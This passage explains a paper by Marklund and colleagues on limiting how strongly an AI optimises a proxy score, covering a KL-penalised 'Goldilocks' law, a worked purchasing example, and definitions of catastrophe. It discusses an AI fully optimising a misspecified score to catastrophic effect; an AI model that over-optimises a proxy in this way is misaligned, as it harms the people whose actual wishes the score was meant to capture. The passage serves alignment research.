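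If designers can't supply enough information, they can limit how strongly the AI optimises. In Marklund and colleagues' approach, the reference policy chooses uniformly among the best uninformed policies. The AI then maximises the same objective as in training with a KL penalty, where λ, the strength of optimisation, equals 1/β. When λ is zero, the AI copies the reference policy. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) illustrates the effect of increasing λ with a four-state example. Mild optimisation makes the two best-scoring states more likely, while strong optimisation makes only the best one more likely. As λ grows without bound, the probability of exceeding any score below the maximum approaches 1.

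Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. No matter how few bits the designers can supply, some proxy score within that limit, combined with some λ above zero, lets the AI do better than the contemporary value. If fully optimising the same score would be catastrophic, an intermediate strength of optimisation is therefore better than either extreme.

The proof multiplies the true reward by a small factor η and adds random noise, which leaves very little information about what people want. For small λ, the gain in true reward is approximately

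λ × η × (average variance in true reward among the reference's policies)

This is positive if some policies are sometimes better than others. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally often between a purchasing plan that saves 1% and one that saves 3%, and the designers don't know which is which. The variance of the savings is 1. With λ and η both at 0.1, the average saving rises from 2% to about 2.01%.

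The theorem shows that a suitable score and strength exist, but it gives designers no way to find them. It also doesn't apply to every proxy score. If a reward model systematically scores worse answers higher, even slight optimisation does harm. The theorem assumes an uninformed reference policy, but the same calculation works for any fixed one. Slightly optimising a score with this kind of noise would therefore also improve on an imitator of the buyers, provided that the imitator's plans vary in quality.

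The argument that full optimisation is catastrophic has more doubtful assumptions. It treats the rewards of different outcomes as independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, where A becomes the probability that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this may help little, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. It could help a lot if the outcomes were independent. For example, if each of 1,000 outcomes in a group had a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the chance that at least one was possible would be about one in 1,000, so the score would need about a thousandth of the information.

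The theorem also assumes that what people want is unrelated to which outcomes are possible. In a later paper on how to define catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues themselves note that people evolved to want oxygen on a planet that has it, and that people have already changed the world to suit them better. Either fact could make good outcomes easier to reach than the theorem implies.

The later paper also calls a definition of catastrophe based on an unrelated goal problematic, because it depends on what an agent with that goal would actually do. Its replacement is the definition based on deploying no agent and on a future unrelated to human preferences. If these have values V₀ and V⊥, performance V is catastrophic to degree η, now a number from 0 to 1, if

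V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀

In the paper's gridworld, V₀ is about 7.8 and V⊥ is zero, so an agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree 0.5. The paper also uses the building game Minecraft as an example. A map filled with random blocks has none of the city a player spent years building, but it is also very unlikely to contain anything the player would hate.

As an alternative to limiting optimisation, Marklund and colleagues suggest letting the AI keep learning what people want as it works. The purchasing AI could ask the buyers about a plan with no spare parts before following it, so nobody would have to foresee that plan when writing the score. Marklund and colleagues do not establish when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
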